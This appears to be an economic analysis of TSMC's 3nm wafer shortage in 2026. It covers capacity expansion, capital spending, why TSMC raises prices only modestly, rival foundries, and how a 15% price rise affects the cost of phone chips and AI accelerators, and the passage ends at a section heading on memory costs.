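Chiam and colleagues argued in March that TSMC could not start many more 3nm wafers because it lacked the cleanroom space for more tools. They expected this to keep supply below demand for two years.

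TSMC's own decisions suggest that it is short of factory space. On a call in April, the company said it would wind down two old factories that use wafers smaller than 300 mm and use the space to support leading-edge products. When an analyst asked whether TSMC would build more cleanroom space in advance, Wei replied that it was speeding up both construction and tool purchases.

Tools have since become scarcer. TSMC said in July that it foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion, but by October it described the supply of tools as tight, according to the transcript published by 张. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply* (2026), which summarises a Taiwanese report, adds that a TSMC senior vice president cited shortages of workers and tools in September. TSMC's forecast of its tool purchases for 2026 had nearly doubled in about six months. Its investment budget for the year rose by only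 about 15% over the same period, so either TSMC will pay for many of those tools later or the summary omits some detail.

Cleanroom space is probably still the main limit on 3nm production in Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of its wafers. It can't be the limit at the second Arizona factory, which has had a finished building since January and is waiting for its tools to be installed and qualified.

### How fast 3nm capacity has grown

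The table compares the unofficial capacity figures from Commercial Times and TechNode for the first half of 2026 with newer figures for the end of 2025 and the next two expansion steps. *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (정, 2026) takes the newer figures from Taiwan's United Daily News, which reported that TSMC had shared its expansion plans with suppliers.

| Date | 3nm wafers a month | Status |
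|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 120,000–130,000 | Reported |
| Early 2026 | About 130,000 | Reported |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 160,000–175,000 | Reported |
| End of 2026 | 180,000 | Forecast |
| Mid-2027 | 210,000 | Forecast |

The investment firm Wedbush expected TSMC's 3nm capacity to reach 180,000 wafers at the start of the fourth quarter, two to three months ahead of plan, according to 钛媒体's *台积电3纳米制程产能有望加速，Q4或可冲击18万片*.

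If these figures are right, capacity will have grown by almost 40% during 2026, before any of the new 3nm factories opens, so most of the increase must have come from buildings TSMC already had. The jump of 23% to 35% between early 2026 and the second quarter is suspiciously large for such a short time. Some sources may be counting the wafers the lines are rated for, while others count the wafers TSMC actually starts.

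A factory can make more wafers than its rated capacity because the rating assumes a certain speed for each tool and a certain amount of time lost to maintenance, breakdowns and test wafers. If a line rated at 170,000 wafers a month makes 175,000, its utilisation is 103%. Chiam and colleagues expected 3nm to run above 100% in the second half of 2026. Running at that level leaves a factory with no slack, so it has more trouble catching up after a breakdown.

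Wei said in January that using AI in TSMC's own factories could improve productivity by 1% or 2%, which he described as free. At 170,000 wafers a month, a 1% gain would add about 20,000 wafers a year without new construction.

### Getting more from existing factories

TSMC's biggest short-term measure is probably converting 5nm tools to 3nm. The two nodes use many of the same kinds of machine, including EUV scanners. The cleanroom and most of the tools are already in place, so conversion avoids both main bottlenecks.

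Converting 5nm production lines to 3nm removes more 5nm wafers than it adds 3nm wafers, because each 3nm wafer goes through more steps. Nvidia still needs 5nm wafers for its Blackwell chips.

TSMC's accounts are consistent with a squeeze on 5nm capacity. The node's share of wafer revenue fell from 36% in the first quarter of 2026 to 28% in the third. Total revenue rose by 30% over the same period, so 5nm revenue was roughly flat if wafers made up a constant share of the total. It would have been about $13 billion a quarter if all revenue came from wafers. But customers choosing to move to 3nm would have had the same effect, so the accounts do not show how many tools TSMC converted.

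TSMC can also move wafers instead of tools. Chiam and colleagues report that it sends 3nm wafers to other factories for certain layers. A factory's most heavily loaded group of tools limits its output, so taking even one layer away from that group can help. N3E needs up to 19 EUV layers. At 19 layers per wafer, EUV scanners that can print 190,000 layers a month are enough for 10,000 wafers. If those scanners were the limit and another factory printed one of the layers, they could handle about 10,560 wafers, or almost 6% more. Moving wafers between factories takes time and adds a risk of contamination.

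TSMC says it can also share capacity more broadly among its 7nm, 5nm and 3nm nodes, which it describes as flexible capacity support. If 7nm lines have free time on a tool that 3nm also needs, they can do some of the 3nm work. Unlike converting a line, this is easy to reverse when 7nm orders pick up. It works only for steps that the older tools can do precisely enough, which rules out many of the finest layers.

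These measures are limited because TSMC can convert each 5nm tool only once, and the spare time on older lines will run out. In January Wei said that TSMC would focus on productivity in 2026 and 2027, and that capacity would increase significantly only in 2028 and 2029.

### The new 3nm factories

In April 2026 TSMC announced plans for three more 3nm factories, in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. In October it added a fourth, the second new one in Tainan. Liu's *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up* and Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) also reported this addition. The table gives the dates from the October call.

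| Factory | Start of volume production | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, first new factory | First half of 2027 | On schedule |
| Arizona, second factory | Third quarter of 2027 | Building complete, tools going in |
| Tainan, second new factory | First half of 2028 | Newly announced |
| Kumamoto, Japan, second factory | 2028 | On schedule |

Both Tainan dates are surprisingly early. Wei says a factory takes two to three years to build, but TSMC announced the first about a year before production and the second 15 to 20 months before. Work on the first must have begun well before the announcement. TSMC has not explained the schedule for the second, but according to 莊 it already has 20 wafer and packaging factories in the Tainan science park, so it has staff, suppliers and utilities nearby. The Arizona and Japanese factories will cost more to run, which lowers TSMC's margins.

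Only the first Tainan factory is likely to add many wafers in 2027. Its opening is consistent with the reported rise of about 17%, from 180,000 to 210,000 wafers a month, by the middle of that year.

### Why TSMC used to stop adding capacity

TSMC has historically stopped expanding a node once it reached its target capacity. The company gives its newest node priority for land in Taiwan because that node's factories have to work closely with the research teams there. New 3nm factories in Tainan therefore take land, builders and engineers that could have gone to 2nm.

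The old practice also made financial sense. Sunny Lin, an analyst at UBS, pointed out in January that a node's revenue used to peak in its second or third year of mass production. A factory that takes two to three years to build would have opened just as customers were leaving. A node also becomes very profitable once TSMC has written off the cost of its tools, which should happen in about 2027 for the earliest 3nm tools. New factories will need expensive new tools, and TSMC will have to write off their cost too.

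Demand for each node now lasts longer. Wei explained that new groups of customers keep arriving after the first, as AI companies did at 3nm, so revenue no longer drops after its peak. The factories due in 2028 will open more than five years after 3nm entered production. They will need orders well into the 2030s to pay off, so TSMC is taking a real risk that demand won't last that long.

TSMC says that the capacity to make 1,000 wafers a month costs substantially more at 2nm than at 3nm, so the same investment buys more 3nm capacity.

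### Did TSMC invest too little?

TSMC began 2026 with an investment budget of $52 billion to $56 billion. In April it said it would spend close to the top of that range, and in July it raised the budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion, which it kept in October. Wei attributed the July increase mainly to rising demand and secondly to higher tool prices, so part of the extra money buys no extra capacity. About 70% to 80% of the budget goes to advanced nodes, including 2nm, and TSMC does not give a figure for 3nm.

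The company had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September. To reach even the bottom of its range, it would have to spend $19.4 billion in the fourth quarter, compared with $15.7 billion in the second. Late tool deliveries could easily push some of that spending into 2027.

Wei said in January that the 2026 budget would contribute "almost none" of that year's supply and only a little of 2027's, so the 2026 shortage depends more on what TSMC spent a few years earlier.

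Chiam and colleagues write that AI demand caught TSMC "flat-footed". The AI boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's annual spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025. The totals TSMC gave in January imply it spent about $33 billion a year in 2021 and 2022, then about $30 billion a year in 2023 and 2024.

| Year | Capital spending | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $29.8 billion | 33% |
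| 2025 | $40.9 billion | 33% |
| 2026 | $60–64 billion (budget) | 34–36% |

The 2026 share assumes that revenue grows 44%, as TSMC forecast in October. Spending has stayed close to a third of revenue, so even the record 2026 budget mostly reflects higher sales. This supports the criticism, because a factory takes years to build and TSMC needs to invest before the revenue arrives.

It is less clear that TSMC should have known better. Phone and PC sales were weak in 2023, and the AI industry's early shortages were in advanced packaging and in power for data centres, which would have given TSMC little reason to build more 3nm lines. Wei also had to consider the risk of building too much, and in January he said that careless investment on this scale would be a "big disaster" for TSMC. Still, an analyst on that call said TSMC's AI customers had been short of supply since 2024. Increasing spending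 earlier would have helped by 2027.

Spending is likely to keep rising. 张 reported that analysts surveyed by Bloomberg expected an average of $75 billion for 2027, with UBS forecasting as much as $90 billion.

### Why more wafers would not be enough

An AI accelerator needs 3nm dies, advanced packaging and HBM, and the scarcest of these limits how many accelerators TSMC's customers can sell. If there are enough dies for 1.2 million accelerators, enough packaging for 1.1 million and enough HBM for 1 million, the industry can finish 1 million. Making 20% more wafers would then only add more unused dies.

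Chiam and colleagues' estimates imply that one 3nm wafer is enough for about six Rubin GPUs. TSMC reportedly plans to add capacity for 30,000 wafers a month by mid-2027. If all of those wafers went to Rubin, they would supply roughly 190,000 GPUs a month. Each GPU would need its own CoWoS package and eight stacks of HBM, so together they would require about 1.5 million extra stacks a month.

In March, Chiam and colleagues thought packaging was becoming less of a problem. They reasoned that TSMC was planning CoWoS capacity around the number of 3nm wafers, since packaging lines are useless without dies. That now looks too optimistic. Wei said in July that packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth", and that the machines that test finished chips were also scarce. In September, DIGITIMES's *台積3/2奈米、CoWoS仍吃緊 AWS、聯發科、TPU產能配置有變* (2026) described 3nm, 2nm and CoWoS capacity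 as still falling short of demand.

Packaging is easier to expand than wafer production, partly because other companies can do it. TSMC has outsourced some CoWoS work to specialists such as ASE and Amkor, and Google and Amazon have begun to use EMIB, Intel's rival technology, for some of their chips. Wei said he welcomed this, because a die packaged at Intel still comes from a TSMC wafer. TSMC is also considering expanding its own CoWoS capacity to 260,000 wafers a month by the end of 2028, according to 정.

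TSMC has much less control over HBM, which comes mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. These companies are short of cleanroom space too, and each new accelerator needs more memory than the last. Rubin has 50% more HBM than the original Blackwell, so the same amount of memory supplies a third fewer GPUs. Chiam and colleagues add that the memory makers were struggling to produce enough HBM at the speeds Nvidia wanted.

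Memory makers also had less reason to switch production to HBM in 2026, because ordinary memory had become about as profitable. Chiam and colleagues expected that customers would have to pay more for extra HBM, probably from 2027.

More 3nm wafers would still help customers whose chips need neither HBM nor CoWoS, such as phone makers.

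## Why does TSMC raise prices in small steps, and can customers leave?

A 15% rise is modest for a company whose customers want far more wafers than it can make. When demand exceeds supply by as much as Wei described in July, a seller can usually keep raising its price until the gap closes, but TSMC has chosen not to raise its price that far.

### What price would end the shortage?

The market-clearing price is the price at which buyers want exactly as much as sellers can supply. Suppose a foundry can make 100 wafers and charges $20,000 for each. The customers in this table are invented.

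| Customers | Wafers wanted | Most they would pay per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 70 | $50,000 |
| PC chip companies | 50 | $28,000 |
| Phone makers | 30 | $22,000 |

At $20,000 a wafer, the foundry receives orders for 150 wafers. After a 15% rise, to $23,000, the phone makers drop out and orders fall to 120, still more than the foundry can make. The shortage ends at $28,000, when a wafer is barely worth buying for the PC chip companies and they settle for the 30 that the AI companies leave.

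The foundry would earn $2.8 million at the market-clearing price and $2 million at the old one, for the same wafers and the same production cost. If it keeps the old price, it has to ration the wafers by some method other than price. The customers that get wafers keep the $800,000 the foundry gives up.

The gap between TSMC's price and the market-clearing price depends on the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which orders fall when the price rises by 1%. If demand is 40% above supply and the elasticity e is constant, the price has to rise by a factor of 1.4^(1/e) to bring demand down to supply. That is a rise of 40% if e is 1, 96% if e is 0.5 and 284% if e is 0.25. A 15% rise would reduce orders by only 13%, 7% or 3%, respectively.

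Outsiders do not know the real elasticity of demand, but it is probably low for AI chips because the wafer is a small part of the cost of a data centre. On any of these assumptions, a 15% price rise would leave most of the shortage in place, and TSMC would still have to ration supply.

### What TSMC's managers say about prices

At TSMC's shareholder meeting in June 2026, Wei said he would "like" to raise prices, as competitors had done, according to a BBC article that MyJoyOnline republished. On the same day, the BBC asked Wendell Huang, the chief financial officer, whether TSMC was likely to charge customers more. PC Gamer's *The BBC quizzed chip maker TSMC on the possibility of increased prices* quotes him as replying, "We don't increase the price suddenly, four fold, five fold". Huang also said that inflation had raised TSMC's costs.

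Ruling out a fivefold rise leaves plenty of room, as PC Gamer pointed out by asking about twofold or threefold.

On the July earnings call, JPMorgan analyst Gokul Hariharan argued that a leading-edge foundry should be more profitable than a memory maker because it has fewer competitors. Wei replied that TSMC was its customers' partner and that they could not survive a price increase of "4x or 5x". "I don't want to squeeze them out from the market," he said. He said he was "really jealous" of a memory company's 86% gross margin but would be happy with 68%, close to the 67.7% TSMC had just reported.

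In a written statement in June, TSMC told Culpium that its pricing was "strategic, not opportunistic". In another in July, it said that it set prices according to long-term customer value and strategy, not short-term market conditions (박, 2026, *TSMC, 내년 반도체 생산가격 최대 10% 올린다*).

All this is consistent, but TSMC would probably say much the same if it were really worried about losing customers or attracting regulators' attention. Its restraint also makes commercial sense.

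### Why holding back can pay

A chip designer builds each product around one foundry's process and can't easily leave until the next product. The foundry could take advantage of this by raising the price, which economists call a hold-up. Customers know the risk, so a foundry that has never done this has an advantage when they choose where to make their next chip. Wei's repeated claim on the July call that TSMC was "very trustable" is partly a sales argument.

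Suppose a customer spends $10 billion a year at TSMC, and TSMC earns an extra $8 billion by charging it 40% more for two years. If the customer then moves a fifth of its orders to another foundry, TSMC loses $2 billion of revenue a year. At a gross margin of 66%, the lost profit is about $1.3 billion a year, which cancels the gain in about six years. If the machines that filled those orders stand idle, the loss is closer to the full $2 billion, because TSMC has already paid for them, and the gain is gone in about four years.

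This calculation assumes that TSMC can't sell the freed capacity to anyone else. During a shortage it can, so losing a customer costs it almost nothing at first. The cost comes when demand weakens, and TSMC has good reason to care about that because the factories it is building will need orders well into the 2030s.

Small rises are also less likely to make it cheaper for a customer to leave than to stay. Suppose moving a chip to another foundry costs $300 million. A customer that buys 50,000 wafers over the product's life, at $20,000 each, would pay $150 million more after a 15% rise, so it would stay. A customer that buys 200,000 would pay $600 million more, so it has a reason to leave. After a 5% rise, that larger customer would pay only $200 million more, so it would stay too.

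박 reported that TSMC was considering raising prices in stages to limit the burden on its customers. Small steps give customers time to budget, and TSMC can stop if the market turns. But a customer that expects a rise every year will add up the increases, so small steps delay a decision to leave more than they prevent it.

TSMC can also charge more without raising the price of every wafer. Shilov (2026), in *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services*, described a reported premium of 10% to 15% on volume beyond a customer's original requirement. That would bring the price of the extra wafers closer to the market-clearing price while regular orders stay cheaper. In November, TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) added that some customers might have to pay in advance.

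Politics may also matter, although Wei and Huang did not mention it when explaining their prices. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, many of its largest customers are American, and Washington has been pressing chipmakers to produce more in the United States. Doubling prices would give American politicians a strong argument for more aid to Intel, which Wei already describes as having "very strong US Government support".

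### Why memory makers behave differently

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron raised memory prices by 65% to 90% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Culpium, and some of their gross margins doubled. With the same rise, a $20,000 wafer would cost between $33,000 and $38,000. PC Gamer's *tsmc admits its jealous of memory chipmakers margins* (2026) mentions predictions that memory prices will rise by up to a further 50% in the third quarter.

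Ordinary memory follows common standards, so a server maker can switch suppliers fairly easily. Suppliers charge what they can when memory is scarce, and buyers choose the cheapest supplier when it is plentiful, so a memory maker that held its prices down in 2026 could not have counted on much loyalty later.

Memory prices also fall much further than TSMC's. The big memory makers lost money on their chips in 2023, while TSMC's gross margin stayed above 50%. A foundry customer that pays less than the market-clearing price in a boom and keeps ordering in a slump gives TSMC steady demand that the memory makers lack. Hariharan was right that TSMC has fewer competitors, but that mainly shows that it could charge more, not that doing so would bring in more money over ten years.

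The memory boom still seems to have influenced TSMC. Culpium's sources said that managers, after watching the memory makers profit, had told sales staff to find ways to charge more.

### Do higher costs explain the rise?

In July, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that TSMC planned to raise prices in 2027 because of more expensive materials and equipment and the cost of new factories abroad, according to TechNews' *傳台積電 2027 年調漲晶圓代工價格！先進、成熟製程最高漲 10%* (2026). Wei's remark that month about tool prices supports the claim about equipment.

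Those costs are real, but TSMC's margins are much higher than they were before them.

| Period | Gross margin |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 56.1% |
| 2025 | 59.9% |
| Q3 2025 | 59.5% |
| Q2 2026 | 67.7% |
| Q3 2026 | 66.4% |
| Q4 2026 (forecast) | 65–67% |

The full-year figures come from TSMC's results as quoted on SemiWiki, and the quarterly ones from TSMC's 2025 release, its July call and the October transcript by 张. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, revenue rose 41%, but the margins imply that production costs rose only 17%, from about $13.4 billion to $15.7 billion.

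TSMC's 2nm process and overseas factories are holding down its gross margin. The company said in July that 2nm would lower the margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of 2026. In October it estimated that its overseas factories would lower it by nearly 2 points in 2026, rising to 3 to 4 points over the next few years. Without both effects, the third-quarter margin would have been above 71%.

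At TSMC's average margin of 66%, which the company expected 3nm to reach in 2026, a $20,000 wafer costs $6,800 to make. A 15% price rise adds $3,000, so production costs would have to rise by 44% to offset it. If costs rose by 15%, or $1,020 per wafer, a price rise of about 5% would cover the increase. TSMC would need the full 15% only to keep its margin at 66%.

The overseas factories are a better explanation for small yearly rises. If their effect on TSMC's margin grows from 2 points to 3 or 4, the company would have to raise prices across all its business by about 3% to 6% to keep its margin at 66%. In autumn 2025, Taiwanese newspapers reported yearly rises of 3% to 5%.

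If wafers bring in 85% of TSMC's revenue, 3nm accounts for about 28% of the total, and a 15% price rise on 3nm alone would increase total revenue by 4.2%. Gross margin would rise from 66% to about 67.4%, making up for less than half of the dilution from 2nm.

It is also hard to see, on cost grounds, why 3nm customers should pay for 2nm's early production problems or for factories in Arizona. They would pay because they have nowhere else to go. Higher costs may influence when TSMC asks for more money and how it justifies the request, but the shortage allows it to ask.

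The cost argument will probably get stronger, because TSMC will spread the cost of the tools it buys in 2026 over several years, and little of that year's record investment has reached its margins yet. 杨 (2026), in *报道：台积电明年1月起上调晶圆代工价格3%至6%，订单能见度延伸至2030年*, relays a frequently quoted estimate that building a factory costs TSMC four to five times as much in the United States as in Taiwan. This figure exaggerates the problem, since it most likely refers to construction alone. The machines make up most of the bill for an advanced factory and cost about the same anywhere, so an American wafer doesn't cost four times as much.

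### How large are the other foundries?

TSMC's share of the foundry market rose from 70.4% in the fourth quarter of 2025 to a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The table's figures are TrendForce estimates, taken from Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) and 金融界's *TrendForce：二季度全球前十大晶圆代工厂合计产值接近534.9亿美元 再创新高* (2026).

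| Foundry | Revenue, Q2 2026 | Market share |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | $40.2 billion | 72.5% |
| Samsung | $3.3 billion | 5.9% |
| SMIC | Just over $3 billion | 5.4% |
| UMC | $2.2 billion | 3.9% |

These shares cover all nodes, so they understate TSMC's lead in the newest ones. UMC makes no advanced chips, and American export controls keep SMIC, a Chinese company, from buying EUV machines. If wafers were 85% of TSMC's revenue, its advanced nodes brought in about $26 billion in the quarter, eight times Samsung's entire foundry revenue.

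A large AI company wanting to leave TSMC in 2026 could not have found enough capacity elsewhere. Even if Samsung had doubled its foundry business, that would have added only about 6% to the world's foundry revenue.

### What does it take to move a chip?

Every foundry has its own design rules, which set how narrow and close together the lines on a chip can be, and its own library of ready-made circuits. A customer that switches foundries keeps the logic of its chip but has to lay it out again and check that every signal still arrives on time. It must also replace any bought-in blocks, such as memory interfaces, that exist only for the old process. Then it pays for a new set of masks, the stencils that carry the pattern, and waits months for test chips. If they have faults, it corrects the design and waits for new ones.

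Wei said in July that choosing a foundry was not like buying milk from 7-Eleven, where an unhappy customer can go to the next shop. He estimated that switching takes about five years, including preparing the capacity and increasing production. That is long for a customer moving to a manufacturing process that already works. If the rival has capacity, the move should take two to three years, about as long as preparing a new chip at TSMC.

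Large chip designers can change foundries when they have a strong enough reason, but two that did so ended up at TSMC. Nvidia used Samsung for most of its 2020 generation of gaming GPUs and went back to TSMC for the next one. Qualcomm moved its flagship phone chip from Samsung to TSMC in 2022, in the middle of a product generation.

A rival's lower yield can cancel out its lower wafer price. If TSMC charges $23,000 for a wafer with 100 dies, after a 15% rise, and 80 of them work, each good die costs about $288. If a rival charges $18,000, which is 22% less, but only 60 work, each good die costs $300.

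### Samsung and Intel

Samsung is the most obvious alternative, since it already makes advanced chips for other companies. Farooqui (2026) reports in *Despite uptick, Samsung foundry revenue remained far behind TSMC in Q2 2026* that Samsung has won significant new orders in 2026. Its best-known contract dates from July 2025, when it agreed to make Tesla's AI6 chip in Texas in a deal worth $16.5 billion that runs to the end of 2033. Qualcomm has since discussed returning to Samsung for 2nm chips.

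The Tesla contract is worth about $2 billion a year on average. That is around 15% of Samsung's foundry revenue at its current rate, but only about 1% of the revenue TSMC expects in 2026.

金融界 reports that Samsung has also raised its prices for 5nm, 4nm and newer nodes, rather than using the shortage to undercut TSMC. A customer that moves to Samsung to escape TSMC's price rises may therefore save less than it hoped. The increases reportedly helped Samsung's revenue grow by 1.8% in the second quarter, while TSMC's grew by 12%.

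Intel may also raise its prices. Li (2026), in *TSMC raises 2027 chip prices, giving Intel fresh pricing room*, wrote that TSMC's plans had prompted discussion of whether Intel could adjust its own prices more freely. When the largest supplier raises its prices, smaller ones can raise theirs and still charge less.

Intel reportedly has a preliminary deal to make some chips for Apple, its most important prospect. Apple has been TSMC's model customer for years, so even a small order would show other companies that Intel's process is good enough to try. But the deal can't relieve Apple's shortage of 3nm wafers in 2026, because Apple first has to adapt a design to Intel's process and test it.

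Intel has made more progress in packaging, where its EMIB technology already has large customers. Haas Liu, an analyst at Bank of America, asked Wei in July whether this could help Intel win wafer orders too. Wei said packaging and wafer manufacturing are two different businesses, and that otherwise ASE, which only packages chips, would count as a wafer competitor. The comparison is weak because Intel has advanced wafer factories to offer its packaging customers and ASE doesn't. A company that already sends its dies to Intel has at least dealt with Intel's engineers and seen whether Intel delivers on time.

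### Terafab

Elon Musk is making the most ambitious attempt to depend less on TSMC. Tesla and SpaceX plan to build Terafab, a complex in Grimes County, Texas, that would make, package and test processors and memory. 凤凰网's *马斯克拟与台积电重谈Terafab合作 晶圆厂运营权成谈判焦点* (2026) puts the first phase at about $16.8 billion. The chips would go into Tesla's robots and driverless taxis and into data centres that SpaceX wants to put in space.

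Musk hopes to have a first test chip in May or June 2027 and to reach volume production in the second half of 2028, a schedule he calls "very aggressive". He also expects difficulty getting lithography machines. Even with decades of experience, TSMC needs a year or more to start volume production in a finished building. TSMC also plans to invest almost four times as much in 2026 alone as Terafab's first phase would cost. Terafab is therefore very unlikely to ease the 3nm shortage before 2029.

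TSMC is still taking the project seriously. Wei confirmed in October that TSMC was evaluating cooperation with Terafab, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) reported. He was flexible about who would own the factory but insisted that TSMC run it. A week earlier, Musk had said that his companies would build and run Terafab themselves and that TSMC could rent part of it, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC 회장 "테라팹 운영은 우리가"…머스크에 선긋기*.

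Musk wants to modify the machines and eventually build his own, and people in the industry told 박 that chipmakers fear giving away their know-how to a customer who could become a competitor. Wei did not mention this concern. In early November, DIGITIMES reported that Musk was reconsidering and might offer TSMC a larger role, possibly including joint investment and packaging. The two sides had not settled the ownership or the division of work.

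Intel joined the Terafab project in April, and its chief executive reaffirmed this in October. TSMC therefore has a reason to take part even if it doubts the schedule, because Terafab could otherwise give Intel a large customer and a place to improve its manufacturing process. Wei said in October that TSMC did not intend to leave business to others.

### Are the orders that have moved really small?

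According to 杨, supply-chain sources told DIGITIMES in September that the orders Google, Apple and Nvidia had moved away from TSMC were mostly small or for non-core chips. The sources had seen no clear change in how many wafers TSMC's main high-end customers were ordering.

TSMC's growing market share fits this claim but is weak evidence for it. In a shortage, other customers take any wafers that one gives up, so TSMC's revenue would look the same even if important orders had left. Rivals' revenue is more informative. Samsung's grew 1.8%, compared with 11.5% for the ten largest foundries combined, so Samsung can't have started producing many large new orders by the middle of 2026. Part of its growth came from HBM base dies, some of which are probably for its own memory business.

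Tesla's contract is the best evidence against the description "non-core", because AI6 is meant to be a central chip in its cars and robots. But Tesla is a small customer by TSMC's standards, and the sources were talking about Google, Apple and Nvidia. 杨 also links to a September story whose headline raises the possibility that OpenAI will extend its work with Samsung from HBM to chip manufacturing. If that leads to orders for OpenAI's main accelerator, "non-core" will no longer be accurate.

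The sources' claim is probably right about the orders that rivals are already producing, but it is a poor guide to the next few years. A customer that chose Samsung or Intel for a new chip in 2026 would buy few wafers there before 2028, and by then those companies may also have more capacity. In July, Morgan Stanley analyst Charlie Chan noted that ASML, which makes the EUV machines, had just announced that it would expand its output for 2028, and he asked whether rivals might take more of the machines. Wei answered that technology, manufacturing and customer trust mattered more than money.

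## How much does a 15% rise add to the cost of a chip, and who pays it?

A 15% rise in the wafer price makes every die on the wafer 15% more expensive. That adds about $6 to the cost of a phone processor and between $150 and $470 to the cost of one of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs. Memory added much more to the cost of the same products in 2026.

### The cost of one working die

A customer who pays by the wafer spreads the price over the dies that work:

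cost per good die = wafer price ÷ (dies per wafer × yield)

The usual approximation for the number of dies on a round wafer of diameter d, when each die has area A, is:

dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's area. The second term subtracts the dies that the edge cuts off, and equals the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die. For the 608 mm² Nvidia graphics chip, the formula gives 89 dies, close to the 90 that Tom's Hardware estimated.

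For a high-end phone processor on 3nm, realistic assumptions are a die area of 105 mm², a yield of 85% and a wafer price of $20,000. The formula gives 608 dies per wafer, of which 517 work, so each good die costs about $39. A 15% rise adds $5.80. At the lowest published wafer price, $18,000, it would add $5.20, and at the highest, $27,000, it would add $7.80.

The formula doesn't exclude the outermost strip of the wafer, which a foundry can't use. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group estimates the parts that go into AI chips, allows 3 mm for this strip. Excluding it reduces the count from 608 to 583 dies per wafer and adds less than $2 to the cost of each die.

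A better yield can cancel out a price rise. To offset 15%, the phone chip's yield would have to go from 85% to almost 98%, which is close to impossible. A large accelerator die with a 60% yield would need to reach only 69%, a plausible improvement over a year or two of production. Designers of large chips therefore have more room to offset the price rise by improving yield.

### An AI accelerator

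There are two ways to estimate how many accelerators come from a 3nm wafer, and they disagree by a factor of three.

In the extreme case from Chiam and colleagues, a quarter of the phone makers' wafers, about 109,000, would be enough for 0.7 million Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million TPU v7s, which is 6.4 Rubins or 13.7 TPUs per wafer. At those rates, a $3,000 rise in the price of a wafer adds about $470 to the cost of each Rubin and about $220 to the cost of each TPU.

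Chiam and colleagues estimate that 5% of the wafers would make 0.1 million Rubin GPUs, which works out to 4.6 per wafer instead of 6.4. The difference is only due to rounding, because 6.4 per wafer would give 0.14 million GPUs, which rounds to 0.1 million.

The other way to estimate the added cost is to start from the size of the chip. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) reports that Rubin has two dies of around 800 mm² each. About 65 such dies fit on a wafer. At an assumed yield of 60%, 39 of them work, which is enough for 19 GPUs, and a 15% rise in the wafer price adds only $154 to each. If one in five GPUs then fails in packaging, the rise adds $193 to each working GPU.

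| Chip | Finished chips per wafer | 3nm wafer cost per chip | Added by a 15% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor, 105 mm² | 517 | $39 | $6 |
| Rubin GPU, from die size | 19 | $1,030 | $154 |
| Rubin GPU, from SemiAnalysis | 6.4 | $3,120 | $470 |
| TPU v7, from SemiAnalysis | 13.7 | $1,460 | $220 |

Chiam and colleagues may have counted the other 3nm chips that a Rubin system needs, such as Vera CPUs and network switches, but that alone would not explain the difference. Even if those chips took as much 3nm silicon as the GPU itself, the yield would have to be only about 40% to bring the number down to six. The price rise probably adds closer to $154 than $470 to the cost of the GPU's own dies, but the higher figure is useful as a cautious upper estimate.

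### What else is in an accelerator?

The most useful public cost breakdown of a recent Nvidia accelerator is Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. The B200 is a Blackwell chip, so a rise in 3nm prices would not affect it, but its design is similar to Rubin's, with two large dies surrounded by HBM.

| Part of a B200 | Estimated cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
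| HBM | $2,900 | 45% |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Dies and HBM lost in failed packages | $1,000 | 16% |
| Logic dies | $900 | 14% |
| Other parts and assembly (the remainder) | $500 | 8% |

The logic dies, which do all the computing, cost less than a third as much as the memory beside them. Epoch AI assumed a wafer price of $17,000 and a die yield between 40% and 70%, most likely 60%. Using 60% in the formula above reproduces the estimate, giving $874 for the two dies. A 40% yield would raise that to $1,310.

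A 15% rise in wafer prices would add $135 to the cost of a B200's dies. Losses from failed packages would also grow, because the dies in them are lost, bringing the total increase to about $170. That is 2.7% of the production cost and around 0.5% of the selling price, which Epoch AI puts at $30,000 to $40,000.

The packaging losses are the least certain part of the estimate. They could be anywhere from $420 to $1,700, a range several times wider than the cost added by the wafer price rise. Better packaging yields could easily save Nvidia more than TSMC's increase would cost it.

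The proportions are similar for AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon combined. Epoch AI estimates that logic dies made up 13% of these chips' total component cost in the last quarter of 2025, about the same as at the start of 2024, while memory's share rose from 52% to 63%. A 15% rise in the price of the logic dies would have added about 2% to the total. Even if logic's share were 19%, the top of Epoch AI's widest range, the rise would have added less than 3%.

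### From the chip to the rack

Cloud providers mostly buy Rubin in racks of 72 GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs. Morgan Stanley estimates that such a rack costs a large cloud provider about $7.8 million, compared with about $4 million for its predecessor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%*. Each GPU accounts for $55,000 of that, so the 72 GPUs make up about half the price.

A 15% rise in the 3nm wafer price adds between $11,000 and $34,000 to the production cost of the rack's 72 GPUs, or 0.1% to 0.4% of the rack's price. The higher figure is probably enough to cover the added cost of the CPUs and switches as well.

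The wafer price rise adds little to the price of computing. Over five years of constant use, the rack's 72 GPUs would provide about 3.2 million GPU-hours. The rack costs $2.47 per GPU-hour, before electricity and the building, and the wafer price rise adds between a third of a cent and one cent. To keep its gross margin at 73%, roughly its recent average, Nvidia would have to raise its price by almost four times the extra cost, or at most four cents per GPU-hour.

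### Memory adds far more

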